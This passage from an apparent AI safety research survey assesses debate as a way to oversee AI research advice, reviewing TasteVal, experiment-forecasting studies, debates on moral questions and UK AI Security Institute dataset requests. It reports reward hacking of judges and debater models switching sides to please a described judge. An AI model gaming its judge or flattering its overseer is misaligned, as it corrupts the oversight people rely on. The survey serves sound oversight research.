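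Experimenters can also produce the outcomes themselves. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, had 20 models and 24 human experts design experiments for eight unpublished AI research tasks. The same coding model implemented everyone's experiments, so differences in programming skill did not affect the scores. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end H100 processor. If debaters argued for two research plans per question and experimenters ran both to this limit, 100 questions would take 8,000 processor-hours, and more if they repeated runs to reduce noise. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that they designed the tasks to be easy to verify and to give quick feedback. Research advice, however, often concerns choices whose value becomes clear only after years.

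### Checkable parts of an open task

Research advice usually contains some claims an experimenter can check. An adviser might say that a test set overlaps with the training data, that an experiment will take two days, and that its result will change how people train models. The experimenter can check the first claim now and the second after running the experiment, but the third remains a matter of judgment.

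Kanke's study separates these parts. Six models read seven recent papers and proposed 415 small experiments, each with a numerical threshold for its result and a forecast of whether the result would pass. Other model instances attempted every experiment, including those the proposing models ranked last. Whether a result passed is a fact, but it depends heavily on the threshold. For one paper, four experiments tested whether a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. Three model reviewers read all four results as support for the idea. The three experiments with a threshold of 5 percentage points passed, and the one with a threshold of 8 points failed. In a debate over whether the failed experiment would pass, the correct answer would be "no", even though the reviewers thought its result supported the idea.

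The study has no factual answer key for whether an experiment was worth running. Three models rated each experiment's value, and two of them were among the six models being studied. This part of the task therefore has all the problems of using a stronger model's verdict as the answer key.

Scoring only the checkable parts also rewards debaters for neglecting the rest. A plan can contain only true statements and still recommend the wrong project. Written criteria cover more of the task, but Liu and colleagues gave their judges criteria written by the gold-standard model, and reward hacking still occurred.

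### Debates on questions of value

In their original proposal, Irving and colleagues also imagined debates about values. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tried debate on subjective questions, with no answer key or substitute for one. They argue that lying means defending a claim the debater believes is false, so experimenters should measure what the debaters believe.

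The researchers began with 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, and asked four models each question five times. A model's most frequent answer counted as its prior belief. The researchers then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145. The models debated each other with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, as the judge.

In some debates, a model could choose its side after reading a description of a judge whose view conflicted with its own belief. The models often switched to the side the judge supposedly favoured, but rarely switched without a description. The real judge had instructions to be objective, but when the speakers took turns, it favoured the second speaker in almost every pairing. When Carro and colleagues returned to questions with known answers in 2026, they cited this bias as a reason to have both sides write simultaneously.

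All four models won more often when defending their prior beliefs, which Carro and colleagues interpret as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments, it rated those that went against a model's beliefs as clearer and more relevant.

That interpretation is doubtful, because the judge may have shared the debaters' beliefs. For example, the models all put obeying the law above keeping a promise. If the judge did too, a debater defending its own belief would also have been defending the judge's. In simultaneous debates, the judge's verdicts on a question agreed 84.5% of the time, regardless of which models were debating. Carro and colleagues also suspect that the judge's prior beliefs mattered. A better test would compare two models defending the same side of the same question when only one of them believes it.

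Data without an answer key can reveal flattery, order effects and differences in persuasiveness, but not whether debate leads judges to better answers. Carro and colleagues say they cannot compute judge accuracy. Even a clear advantage for sincere debaters would not show that debate improves judges' answers, because a model can sincerely believe something false.

### Two requests from the UK AI Security Institute

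In its research agenda, the UK AI Security Institute asks for two kinds of dataset and says it knows of no earlier work on either. The first is a benchmark that tests reward models, which score other models' answers during training, on research advice. Its creators should show that scores on it don't correlate with the general progress that comes from more computing power and training on checkable tasks.

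This condition is needed because a better score should be evidence of better oversight. If every new model judges research advice better than the last, a rising score may only show that developers trained a larger model. Existing datasets don't clearly meet the condition. On Cooper and colleagues' critiques, models rank much as they do on general leaderboards, even though extended reasoning adds little. In TasteVal, the best models' efficiency relative to the experts has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

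A low correlation with general progress is not enough, because a benchmark with random labels would have one too. The benchmark's creators would also have to show that qualified people agree on the labels well above chance and that differences between models persist across repeated tests.

The second request is for realistic stand-ins for future alignment problems, such as those that might arise when AI systems do research. Larger models should do no better on them than smaller ones (flat scaling) or do worse (inverse scaling). Such problems matter because developers can't expect them to disappear as models grow. Cooper and colleagues describe one way inverse scaling could arise. A more capable model may judge arguments worse if its developer has trained it harder to please users, though their results did not show this.

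Scores that don't improve with scale can be misleading too. With ordinary prompting, several leading models scored near chance on Wen and colleagues' pairs. Training on past outcomes raised GPT-4.1 to 77% but the older GPT-3.5 to only 53.7%, so the newer model had a capability that prompting did not bring out. Dataset creators should therefore try training models on similar problems before claiming that scaling does not help.

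### Should debate research start with checkable tasks?

The best argument for starting with checkable tasks is that they expose failures. Kenton and colleagues could see that their baseline was hacking its judge only because they had withheld the correct answers. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the score from the substitute key kept rising while the answers became useless. A debate procedure that fails on mathematics, where a calculation can settle disputes, also seems unlikely to work on research advice.

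Tasks with an answer key can still test debate, because the judge can't see the key and so faces a real difficulty even when the experimenter doesn't. Critics can reply that a task with an easy automatic check doesn't need debate, since developers can train on the check directly. They are right that the choice of tasks is biased. Questions with keys tend to have short, definite answers and to resemble the problems on which developers train their models most heavily. Both features could make honest arguments easier to produce and check, so success on these questions is much weaker evidence about fuzzy tasks than failure would be.

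Questions about research outcomes partly avoid this bias. Even a panel of experts could not reliably pick the winner in Wen and colleagues' pairs, but the experimenters could score every prediction. Suppose a debate procedure helps on mathematics but not on these pairs, even with debaters that can predict the outcomes. Its success on mathematics then probably depended on steps that the judge could check.
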